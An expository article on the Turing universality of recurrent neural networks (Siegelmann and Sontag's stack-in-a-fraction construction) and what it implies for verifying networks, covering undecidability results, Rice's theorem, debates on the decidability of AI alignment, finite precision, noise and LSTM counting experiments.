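# The Turing universality of recurrent neural networks and what it means for verifying neural networks

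## What did Siegelmann and Sontag prove, and how does a fixed network store an unlimited tape?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a set of simple computing units, called neurons, whose values at each time step depend on the neurons' values at the previous step. Because its signals travel in loops, the network has a memory. A feedforward network has none, since its signals pass only once through a fixed number of layers. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, then both at Rutgers University, proved that a recurrent network with a fixed, finite number of neurons can carry out every computation that a computer program can. The theory of computation shows that no algorithm can answer certain questions about programs, and the same limit applies to networks that can run any program. Anyone who hopes to prove that a network behaves safely therefore has reason to know what the theorem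 assumes.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a control with finitely many states and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under its head. That symbol and the current state determine what it writes in the cell, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it enters a special halting state, and the tape's contents are then the output. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can take a description of any Turing machine as part of their input and simulate it. A class of systems is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some system in the class can carry out the same computation.

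A Turing machine without its tape is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states and no other memory. No finite automaton can read an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s and then repeat it, because at some length there are more possible strings than the automaton has states.

A yes/no question about a class of objects is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every member of the class. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input. If some program H could always do this correctly, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, either output from H about that run is wrong, so H cannot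 exist.

### The theorem

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to build logic gates from threshold neurons, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise. Stephen Kleene developed the connection with finite automata in the 1950s. A network of N threshold neurons has at most 2^N configurations, so it can compute no more than a finite automaton can. To compute more, a network needs either a growing number of neurons or neurons that can each hold more than one bit. Jordan Pollack took the second approach in 1987 with a "neuring machine", a finite network that was universal but used two kinds of neuron and multiplied neurons' values by one another. Pollack conjectured that the multiplications were necessary. According to Siegelmann's 1993 doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, much of the field accepted the conjecture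 and took it as a reason to build networks with these multiplications, called "high-order" connections.

It was false. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, obtained a universal network from weighted sums alone. All its neurons follow one rule:

x(t+1) = σ(Ax(t) + bu(t) + c)

Here x(t) is the list of the N neurons' values at time t, u(t) is the input at that time, A and b hold the weights, and c holds one constant for each neuron. The saturated-linear activation σ acts on each neuron separately. σ(x) is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

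*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) then proved a stronger form of the theorem. For any function φ from bit strings to bit strings that some Turing machine computes, there is a network of this form that computes φ with finitely many neurons and only rational weights (fractions of whole numbers). Every neuron starts at 0. The input string w enters one bit per step on a data line, while a second line carries a 1 as long as the input lasts. If the Turing machine halts on w, the network later outputs φ(w) one bit at a time, and a second output neuron marks the steps that carry the answer. If the machine never halts on w, that second neuron stays at 0 forever.

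The neurons and the weights stay the same for inputs of every length. The theorem requires exact arithmetic, with no rounding of any neuron's value, and sets no limit on the running time. Siegelmann and Sontag proved only that such networks exist, and explicitly left aside training and practicality. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate any rational network, because each update is a finite piece of arithmetic on fractions. The two models therefore compute exactly the same functions.

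### A stack inside a fraction

The difficulty is storing the tape, so the proof first splits it into two stacks. A stack is a list of symbols in which one can only read the top symbol, pop it off, or push a new one on. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the head, and the other holds the symbol under the head and those to its right. In each stack, the symbol nearest the head is on top. To move the head right, the machine pops a symbol off the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one. A finite control with two stacks can therefore do whatever a Turing machine can.

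Two stacks are also a natural way to write small programs. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which describes a software implementation of the construction, gives the example of checking whether the brackets in a string balance. One stack holds the unread input, and the other holds the unmatched opening brackets.

Each stack then becomes one number, held by one neuron. If the stack contains the bits w₁w₂…w_k, with w₁ on top, its value is

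q = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2w_k + 1)/4^k

In other words, q is a fraction written in base 4, with the digit 1 for each bit 0 and the digit 3 for each bit 1. The empty stack has the value 0. Every stack operation is now a line of arithmetic that a neuron can do:

- read the top bit: σ(4q − 2)
- test whether the stack is non-empty: σ(4q)
- push 0: q/4 + 1/4
- push 1: q/4 + 3/4
- pop: 4q − 2·top − 1

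Dividing by 4 shifts all the digits one place to the right and leaves room for a new one. Multiplying by 4 shifts them one place to the left, which puts the top digit in front of the point, and subtracting 2·top + 1 then removes it.

The stack 101, for example, has base-4 digits 3, 1, 3, so q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 = 23/16, which σ cuts down to 1, the correct value. Popping that bit gives 55/16 − 2 − 1 = 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code of 01. Pushing a 0 onto that gives 7/64 + 1/4 = 23/64, which is 1/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, the code of 001.

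The reading step works because q never takes certain values. If the top bit is 0, q is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, however many bits lie underneath. If the top bit is 1, q is at least 3/4 and less than 1. So q never falls strictly between 0 and 1/4 or between 1/2 and 3/4. The function σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 as q goes from 1/2 to 3/4, and σ(4q) does so as q goes from 0 to 1/4, so both return exactly 0 or exactly 1 for every value q can take. A pop leaves a number of the same form, so the gaps remain. Mathematicians call sets with this repeated pattern of gaps Cantor sets.

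Ordinary binary fractions have no such gaps, and Siegelmann and Sontag remark that they would not allow such simple operations. In base 2, the one-bit stack 1 has the value 1/2, and the k-bit stack 011…1 has the value 1/2 − 1/2^k. Their top bits differ, but the difference between their values shrinks toward zero as k grows. A neuron that outputs 0 for one stack and 1 for the other would need a weight of at least 2^k, because its output must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/2^k. But the weights must stay the same for stacks of every depth. Binary fractions also give the stacks 0 and 00 the same value as the empty stack.

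The construction does not need high-precision weights. Siegelmann notes that in one version, every weight is a fraction with a denominator from 1 to 4 and a numerator between −4 and 8. However, a neuron's value needs more digits as the stack it stores grows. A stack of k bits is a fraction with denominator 4^k, which takes 2k binary digits to write out, and the theorem places no bound on k. The network therefore needs unlimited precision in its neuron values to store an unlimited tape. Whether the result holds with limited precision is a separate question.

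### Choosing an operation without multiplying

So far the network can perform each operation, but it also has to perform the right one. Which stack operation comes next depends on the state of the control and on what the stacks show, and the obvious way to make a number depend on a condition is to multiply it by a bit that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. This is where Pollack had used products between neurons. Siegelmann and Sontag get the same effect from σ. If r is a bit and q lies between 0 and 1, then

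rq = σ(q + r − 1)

When r = 1, the right-hand side is σ(q), which equals q. When r = 0, it is σ(q − 1), which equals 0 because q − 1 is not positive. The bit r therefore acts as a gate on q. A similar formula multiplies any number of bits. The product of r₁, …, rₖ is σ(r₁ + … + rₖ − (k − 1)), which is 1 if all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The control has one neuron for each state except the starting state. The neuron for the current state has the value 1 and the others are 0, so in the starting state they are all 0. Suppose the machine has a rule to pop the first stack when it is in state 5 and the top of that stack is 1. A neuron computes the gate r = σ(x₅ + top − 1), where x₅ is the value of the neuron for state 5 and top is the stack's top bit. More complicated conditions work the same way but need more neurons, because any yes/no function of several bits is a sum of products of those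 bits with fixed coefficients, and each product takes one neuron.

In effect, the network computes all four possible next values of the stack and keeps one. If the stack holds 101, the values are 55/64 for leaving it unchanged, 119/256 for pushing 0, 247/256 for pushing 1, and 7/16 for popping. Each value passes through its own gate. If the rule is to pop, three of the gates return 0 and the fourth returns 7/16. The sum of the four is the new stack.

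The same trick loads the input. Let u be the bit on the data line and v the bit on the line that marks the input as present. One neuron, with value y, updates itself by

y(t+1) = σ(y(t)/4 + u(t)/2 + 1/4 + v(t) − 1)

While v is 1, the last two terms cancel and the rest is the push rule, so each arriving bit goes onto the stack. The string arrives last bit first, so its first bit ends up on top. Once v drops to 0, the neuron does too, and another neuron passes the finished fraction to the part of the network that simulates the machine.

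### Size and speed

The 1991 network was cruder than this. It simulated three unary stacks, which are counters. It stored a count of s as q = 1 − 1/2^s, added one by replacing q with q/2 + 1/2, and subtracted one by replacing q with 2q − 1. Siegelmann and Sontag put its size at under 100,000 neurons. A counter that represents a string of n bits may have to count up to about 2^n one unit at a time, and Siegelmann and Sontag later added a note to the paper's abstract acknowledging that the unary encoding causes an exponential slowdown.

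Base-4 stacks removed the slowdown. In the 1992 version, the network simulates T steps of the Turing machine in 4T steps, plus a number proportional to the length of the input. The factor of 4 arises because information passes through four groups of neurons for each step of the machine. A small counter ensures that the network can signal a halt only at every fourth update. Simulating a two-stack machine with s states takes 12s + 50 neurons. By the paper's estimate, a universal two-stack machine needs 84 states, so the network that simulates it has 1,058 neurons.

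*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that "linear time" in this literature means linear in the running time of the simulated machine, which can be far greater than the length of the input. Recurrent networks in deep learning ordinarily take one step per input symbol and then stop, which makes them less powerful.

Later writers usually quote a figure of 886 neurons, from the 1995 journal version. Siegelmann's dissertation gives the breakdown for a network with two levels. The main level has one neuron for each of the 84 states and twelve for each of the two stacks, 108 in all. The other level has 762 neurons, nearly all of which detect combinations of a state and the conditions of the two stacks. Each stack can be empty, have a 0 on top, or have a 1 on top, so there are nine combinations for each of the 84 states. The two levels total 870 neurons, and another 16 for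 input and output bring the count to 886. Siegelmann calls the estimate very conservative.

The other main result of the 1995 paper is that a network can simulate a Turing machine in real time, with one update for each machine step. Siegelmann and Sontag state this separately from the 886-neuron result in the abstract, and in Siegelmann's dissertation the two results belong to different networks. The 886-neuron network has two levels, so it takes two updates per machine step. To reduce this to one, Siegelmann merges the levels, which means that a neuron must use the stack readings before σ has clipped them to 0 or 1. Wider gaps between the encoded stack values make this safe. With two stacks, the base rises from 4 to 40 and the bits become the digits 31 and 39, so a reading that should count as 0 comes out as a large negative number and outweighs any positive ones in the same sum. This construction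 has to allow for many more detectors.

Later work reduced the number of neurons needed. Siegelmann and Margenstern (1999), in *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality*, report that Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon reduced it to 96 in 1994 and Indyk to 25 in 1995. Their own nine-neuron network is not strictly comparable, because it allows a neuron's value to be multiplied by on/off bits and simulates a kind of rewriting system that is much slower than a Turing machine.

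All of these networks use σ, which is flat below 0 and above 1 and so turns a slightly wrong bit back into an exact 0 or 1. The smooth S-shaped sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x) or a rescaled version of it, is more common in practice but is flat nowhere, so small errors spread from every neuron to every other. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved that networks using this sigmoid are also universal. They store information in timing, using an "alarm clock machine". Its control keeps no memory and stays inactive until one of several clocks goes off. It may then delay a clock or lengthen its period before becoming inactive again. Long inactive periods keep the noise low enough for the data to survive. The simulation is exponentially slower than the original machine, and some of the weights solve an equation that involves the exponential function,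 though Kilian and Siegelmann conjecture that rational weights would be enough.

### Integer, rational and real weights

With the saturated-linear σ, what a network can compute turns on the kind of number that its weights are. Siegelmann's dissertation sets out three cases:

| Weights | With unlimited time | In time polynomial in the input length |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | what finite automata recognise | the same |
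| Rational | what Turing machines decide | P |
| Real | every set of bit strings | P/poly |

The proof for integer weights is short. If every neuron starts at 0 and every weight is a whole number, each weighted sum is also a whole number, and σ turns it into 0 or 1. The network therefore has at most 2^N configurations, just like one made of threshold neurons. Fractional weights let a neuron take values such as 55/64, and networks with these weights can simulate any Turing machine. The class P in the table contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, and rational networks solve the same problems in polynomial time.

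Networks with real-valued weights can compute more than Turing machines can. A real number has infinitely many digits, and there may be no algorithm that generates them. Siegelmann's proof encodes an infinite series of logic circuits, one for each input length, in the digits of one weight, again with gaps between the permitted values so that a fixed set of neurons can read them. For any set of strings of a given length, some circuit recognises it, though that circuit may be enormous. A suitable weight therefore exists for every decision problem, including the halting problem. No algorithm can generate the digits of the weight for the halting problem, because it could then be used to solve that problem.

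*Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) shows that networks with real weights can solve any decision problem in exponential time, but only those in the class P/poly in polynomial time. P/poly consists of the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with the help of an advice string that depends only on the length of the input. It is larger than P and includes some problems that no Turing machine can solve. Siegelmann also found an infinite hierarchy of classes between those for rational and real weights, ordered by how much information the digits of the weights carry.

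## What can no algorithm decide about such networks?

A network with rational weights can be written as a finite list of fractions, so a program can take one as input and try to predict its behaviour. But no program can correctly predict, for every such network, whether a given neuron ever reaches the value 1, because the construction by Siegelmann and Sontag turns every question about whether a Turing machine halts into a question of this kind.

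### From a machine to a neuron

Take a Turing machine M and an input string w. In one version of the 1992 theorem, the network has no input lines, and the input is part of its starting state. The reduction then has three steps:

1. Translate M into a network that simulates it.
2. Write w as a base-4 fraction and store it in the neuron for the first stack. Every other neuron starts at 0.
3. Ask whether the neuron for the halting state ever reaches 1.

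By the theorem, that neuron reaches 1 exactly when M halts on w. Suppose some verifier could answer the question in step 3 correctly for every network and every starting state. Steps 1 and 2 followed by this verifier would solve the halting problem, so the verifier cannot exist.

The argument works only if an algorithm can carry out steps 1 and 2. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that this takes only polynomial time. They add that the construction works with the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which is far more common in practice than σ.

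Even for the universal network alone, no algorithm can tell, for every starting state, whether the halting neuron will ever reach 1, because the starting state describes both the machine being simulated and its input.

Siegelmann and Sontag also conclude that no algorithm can determine whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0. This is because we can add a neuron that starts at 1 and computes σ(1 − h), where h is the value of the halting neuron. The new neuron drops to 0 if M halts and stays at 1 otherwise.

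No algorithm can determine whether a network will ever reach an equilibrium, a state that the update leaves unchanged, either. The network that simulates M contains a small counter that keeps cycling, so the network cannot settle while M is running. Suppose that the halting neuron switches on another neuron, which holds itself at 1 and sends a large negative signal to all the rest. They fall to 0 and stay there, so the network reaches an equilibrium if and only if M halts. This matters for associative memories like those John Hopfield studied, in which the starting state is a pattern to recognise and the equilibrium is the answer.

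For threshold networks, the same questions are decidable. Such a network has finitely many configurations, so it eventually returns to an earlier one and then repeats. A verifier can run it until a configuration recurs. Siegelmann and Sontag also expected the question about the value 0 to be decidable for purely linear neurons, though this depended on a conjecture. They found the contrast remarkable because σ is in a sense a combination of a threshold and a linear function.

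### From single points to boxes

Verification tools usually check many inputs at once. To certify that an image classifier is robust, for example, a tool checks whether any point in a small box around one image's pixel values gets the wrong label. The halting reduction, by contrast, concerns a single starting point, which must be the exact code of a string.

Almost no point in a box is such a code, because valid codes use only the base-4 digits 1 and 3. Each digit excludes half of what remains of the interval from 0 to 1, so the set of valid codes has length zero. From any other starting point, the network's behavior may be unrelated to M's. The network might reach the halting state even though M never halts, so a verifier's "yes" would not show that M halts.

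One cannot fix this by first using a ReLU network to convert every point in the box into a valid code. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that any continuous function from a box into the set of valid codes is constant, because there is a gap between any two codes.

Their solution is to let the invalid points in and mark them. For every machine M, they construct a ReLU network with at most four neurons in each layer, which takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones. Applying it repeatedly gives a recurrent network with no further input. The four numbers have separate jobs:

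- x₁ stores the tape to the left of the head.
- x₂ stores the state of the control in its leading digits, followed by the rest of the tape.
- x₃ is scratch space.
- x₄ is a flag, which starts at 0.

Before each simulated step, the network checks the digits that the step depends on. A small group of neurons computes a function of 4x that is 0 when 4x lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which means the leading digit of x is 1 or 3, and positive otherwise. The flag then takes the larger of its old value and this result. If x₁ starts at 5/8, 4x₁ is 2.5, so the function returns 1/2 and the flag never falls below 1/2 after that. Digits that the machine never reaches go unchecked, but they cannot affect its behaviour.

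The verification question is whether any point in a starting box ever reaches a target box, where the control is in its final state and the flag is still 0. In the starting box, both tape values can range over whole intervals. An invalid point can reach the target only if the machine never reads the point's invalid digits, in which case some valid tape gives the same run. The answer is therefore yes exactly when M accepts some tape.

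The difficulty of this question depends on how many steps the verifier has to consider:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| T, written in unary (as T strokes) | NP-complete | Among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions take polynomial time to check |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete | The same, but with exponential time for the check |
| None | Undecidable | No algorithm is correct for every network |

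If the limit on the number of steps is written in unary, the description of the problem is as long as the run, whereas 30 binary digits are enough to allow a billion steps. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but whether NP-complete problems have one is still an open question.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying feedforward ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete even for a single pass through a narrow network of width 4. The higher levels of difficulty arise when a network runs repeatedly, as it does when it steers a vehicle and each output changes the next input.

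The undecidability result makes less use of the flag than the other two results do. The starting box in its proof is a single valid code, so the proof improves on the 1992 result by using a narrower network but not by covering a larger box. The flag still makes it possible to extend the proof to a larger box. If M overwrites each new cell before using it, the tape's original contents no longer matter, and the starting box can again span whole intervals.

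### Rice's theorem

These results concern the values inside a network. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, applies to its input-output behavior. A property is extensional if it depends only on the input-output function a system computes. "Never outputs a 1" is extensional, while "finishes within a minute" is not, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. According to Rice's theorem, every extensional property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

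The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. Given M and w, we can write a program that first runs M on w and then runs G on its own input. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as G and so has the property. If M does not halt, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

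Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of this theorem for what they call RNN machines. One of their main examples is robustness, which they define as continuity, meaning that one can keep the change in the output as small as one likes by keeping the change in the input small enough. This definition is weak, because a network of σ or ReLU neurons that runs for a fixed number of steps always computes a continuous function and so always counts as robust. Such a network can fail to be robust in this sense only if its running time can depend on the input. Robustness with specific numerical limits on both changes avoids this problem and is also extensional.

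The more serious difficulty is the RNN machine itself. It has an infinite row of registers, each able to hold any whole number, and a program of numbered instructions. Some instructions add vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix or apply ReLU. The others come from a simple model of a computer called an abacus: halt, set a register to zero, add one and subtract one, with jumps to other parts of the program. The abacus instructions alone can compute everything a Turing machine can, and Dantsin and Wolpert use only these to prove that their model is universal. The theorem would still hold without the vector instructions, so it is about a programming language that includes vector arithmetic and does not depend on what neurons can compute.

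Extending Rice's theorem to the networks of Siegelmann and Sontag requires algorithms that translate any network into a Turing machine that computes the same function, and any Turing machine into such a network. These algorithms exist when the weights are rational, because the simulations in both directions are explicit constructions. Rice's theorem therefore holds for these rational-weight networks, which have a fixed set of neurons and no registers. It does not carry over to arbitrary real weights, because such a network may have no finite description to give to an algorithm.

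### What remains possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every network, but one can still prove things about a particular network. For example, if the neuron meant to signal an alarm has a constant of 0 and no positive incoming weights, its weighted sum can never exceed 0, so it never signals.

Other proofs may be very hard to find. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. By the 1992 theorem, some recurrent network behaves the same way.

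One can also restrict the class of networks. The construction by Bournez and colleagues multiplies a value by 4 whenever the tape moves, which pushes points further apart, and they believe that networks that never do this are easier to verify over long runs. In language modelling, researchers sometimes try to explain a trained recurrent network by extracting a finite automaton that approximates it. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that, for ReLU networks that assign a weight to every string, no algorithm can determine in general whether a network and a probabilistic automaton are equivalent. If the weights form a valid probability distribution, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the two, because only finitely many strings can have a probability above any given level. But no algorithm can determine, for every ReLU network, whether its weights form a probability distribution.

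Some limits remain even if a verifier can answer "unknown". For the rule "never perform a forbidden action", running a program will eventually reveal any violation. But Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can eventually confirm every safe program without also confirming some unsafe ones. If a verifier takes n bits to describe, it misses some safe program of about n bits. For the rule "eventually answer every request", no procedure can catch all the violations either.

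These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle concludes from simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the programs on which a verifier fails are adversarial rather than typical. A time limit makes all such rules decidable, but a verifier that is always correct must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

### The argument about AI alignment

Several authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) defines an aligned system as one whose score, which depends only on its input-output function, reaches a set minimum. Some systems reach it and others do not, so by Rice's theorem alignment is undecidable for any Turing-complete class of systems. For feedforward networks, Agarwal shows that verifying alignment is NP-hard. Agarwal notes that deployed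 language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not strictly Turing complete, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

Agarwal's separate argument about testing uses systems that output 1 whenever the input is above a threshold θ, and counts them as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so someone who never tests an input in that range cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Agarwal concludes that no fast verifier can certify all the aligned systems and none of the misaligned ones. But this argument only applies to verifiers that have access to nothing but a system's outputs. A verifier that can read θ can check directly whether it is at most 0.05, and many verification tools for neural networks do read the weights.

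Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses Agarwal's result to argue against expecting a general procedure for certifying alignment, but adds that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. For certain rewriting rules, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next version will have the same safety status (safe or unsafe) as the current one. The paper concludes that even if a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be safe.

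This does not follow for all of those rules. The theorem covers safe and unsafe systems together, and the only difficulty may be telling them apart. In one of the paper's examples, a system is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rewriting rule always produces a system that gives an output for at most one input. Once a system is known to be safe, it is always correct to predict that its next version will be unsafe. The conclusion does hold for some other rules, such as one that makes the next version safe only if the current version halts on an input that has no bearing on the current version's safety.

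Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, had already argued that engineers should build only systems that are guaranteed to halt, because no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI systems. If such a system takes inputs of L bits, a verifier can run it on all 2^L inputs and test each output for alignment. Alignment is then decidable, though the check takes far too long in practice. It takes less computation to test each output as the system produces it, and to substitute an approved default for any output that fails. If a language model acts repeatedly in a loop, the loop must also be guaranteed to halt, for example by a limit on the number of steps. They acknowledge that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the test.

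Halting alone is not enough, however. A program can take a number n, run M on w for n steps, and output a forbidden word if M has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if M never halts on w. The exhaustive check also requires inputs of fixed length.

In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system, but argues that a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite system, because a system that modifies itself might become any of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine whether a given sentence of first-order logic is true in every finite structure, so no algorithm can provide such a guarantee in general.

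This does not refute the original proposal, which only requires checking one system at a time. Even a self-modifying system could meet that requirement if every new version had fixed limits on its inputs and running time and passed a check before it ran. The stronger objection is how much computation a check can require. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking even one fixed, finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

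## Does the result survive finite precision?

The undecidability proofs for recurrent networks rely on exact fractions of any length, which hardware does not provide. A graphics processor typically stores each number in 32 bits or fewer and rounds off whatever does not fit. Each bit on a stack takes two binary places in one neuron's value, so fixed precision limits how much tape the network can store. A Turing machine with a bounded tape is only a finite automaton.

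The construction needs unbounded precision, but not infinite precision. Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that the used part of a tape is finite at every step, so each neuron's value has finitely many digits. But no fixed number of digits is enough for every computation.

### Where a 32-bit number runs out

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can store any stack of 12 bits exactly but no stack of 13. A 64-bit number has 53, enough for any stack of 26 bits, or for 27 if the top bit is 0. A top bit of 0 saves a digit because the fraction then begins with the base-4 digit 1, which is 01 in binary, and floating-point numbers don't use a significant digit for a leading zero. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs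 for Language Recognition*, put the limit for 32 bits at roughly 15 zeros, slightly above the exact limit of 12.

If a stack holds twelve 1s, then q = 1 − 1/2^24. Pushing another 1 should give 1 − 1/2^26, but the nearest 32-bit number is 1. The network then reads a top bit of 1, pops it, and gets 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 again. Every later pop does the same, so a program that pops until the stack is empty never stops. Pushing a 0 onto a stack of twelve 0s should give a number halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The usual rule rounds it down to the code for twelve 0s, so the thirteenth 0 disappears. When a stack contains both bits, rounding also damages the bottom first.

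Whether a 12-bit stack survives in 32-bit arithmetic depends on the order of addition. The gate σ(q + r − 1) should return q when r = 1. If the hardware adds q and r first, the sum lies between 1 and 2, where 32-bit numbers are 1/2^23 apart, so the last digit of the stack is lost. If it computes r − 1 first, q is unchanged. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) argue in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that a theorem about a network has to specify rounding, overflow and the order of operations. They trace the apparent contradiction between "RNNs are Turing complete" and "RNNs are finite automata" to different assumptions about arithmetic.

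### Precision, time and noise

The theorem assumes unlimited precision, unlimited running time after the input ends, and no noise. People who object to it often conflate these idealisations, which have different consequences.

A recurrent network with bounded precision is not Turing universal, however long it runs. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a network with D neurons of k bits each is a finite automaton with at most 2^(kD) states. Siegelmann proved that, for any reasonable bound S at least the length of the input, networks with precision proportional to S recognise exactly the languages that Turing machines recognise with tape proportional to S.

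A limit on time has a weaker effect. Weiss and colleagues observe that if a network makes only the usual one update per input symbol, the Turing machine it simulates can use no more tape than the length of the input. The network can therefore recognise at most the context-sensitive languages, a class that leaves out many decidable problems. Every run on a finite input now stops, but with unlimited precision, verification over all inputs remains undecidable, as it does for programs guaranteed to halt. A network can simulate a machine M for as long as symbols keep arriving and raise an alarm if M halts, so deciding whether any input raises the alarm would mean deciding whether M halts.

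Unlike rounding, noise is random and can disturb a value that the hardware could store exactly. It is a particular problem for the stack neurons. While σ corrects small errors in a neuron that holds a single bit, a stack neuron works on the sloping part of σ, and every pop multiplies its error by 4.

Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces analog models of this kind to the power of finite automata. If the noise never exceeds a small enough bound, networks can still recognise everything that finite automata can. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, proved that it makes networks weaker than finite automata. They add random noise to each neuron's weighted sum at every step and require the network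 to answer correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Every such network has a length r such that only the last r symbols affect its answer on strings of r or more symbols. No such network can therefore recognise the strings that begin with 0, although some can recognise the strings that end with 0.

Their conference paper, *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, contains the proof. At each step, the noise has at least a fixed probability c of moving the network to a state drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on its current state. If two copies of the network with different pasts then receive the same symbols, each step multiplies the difference between their probability distributions by at most 1 − c. Eventually the difference is too small for one copy to accept with probability 1/2 + ε and the other with probability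 1/2 − ε, so the network's decision can no longer depend on the earlier input.

The result holds even if the designer chooses the strength of the noise, but r may be enormous. If c is 1 in 10^20, the argument guarantees forgetting only after about 10^20 steps. Ordinary digital circuits are noisy too, but they store data reliably for practical purposes because they keep restoring each signal to 0 or 1. The theorem therefore rules out perfect long-term memory, but it doesn't show that noisy networks have short memories in practice. Noise is a more immediate problem for the stack encoding, because nothing in the network restores the low digits of a fraction.

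### Counting in LSTMs and GRUs

Weiss and colleagues studied networks with finite precision and one update per symbol, and asked whether the popular architectures still differ under these limits. One was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory cell follows the rule

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·c̃

Here f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and c̃ is a proposed change between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1 and c̃ at 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative, with the rule

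h(t) = z·h(t−1) + (1 − z)·h̃

A GRU's new state h is a weighted average, so it can never leave the range from −1 to 1. A simple RNN applies tanh, which keeps its state in the same range. ReLU activations have no upper limit, and a ReLU network can count with two neurons, one for increments and one for decrements. Weiss and colleagues concluded that LSTMs and ReLU networks can recognise some languages that no finite automaton can, while simple RNNs and GRUs remain finite-state.

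They tested this on two languages, aⁿbⁿ (some number of a's followed by equally many b's) and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with one 10-dimensional layer, using negative examples whose letter counts did not all match. They then tried longer strings, along with 1,000 random test strings per language whose letter counts differed from a common n by at most 2. In the test strings, n went up to 200 for aⁿbⁿ and 150 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

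| | aⁿbⁿ | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest n in training | 100 | 50 |
| LSTM works well up to | n = 256 | n = 100 |
| Early GRU errors | Accepts one b too many when n is above 38 | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
| LSTM test accuracy | 100% | 98.6% |
| GRU test accuracy | 87.0% | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTMs' memory cells showed particular dimensions acting as counters, rising and falling steadily as the network read the letters. The GRUs had no such clear counters. The LSTMs failed on longer strings because their gates stayed slightly below 1. A cell might go up by 0.99 for each a but down by only 0.98 for each b, and the discrepancy accumulated.

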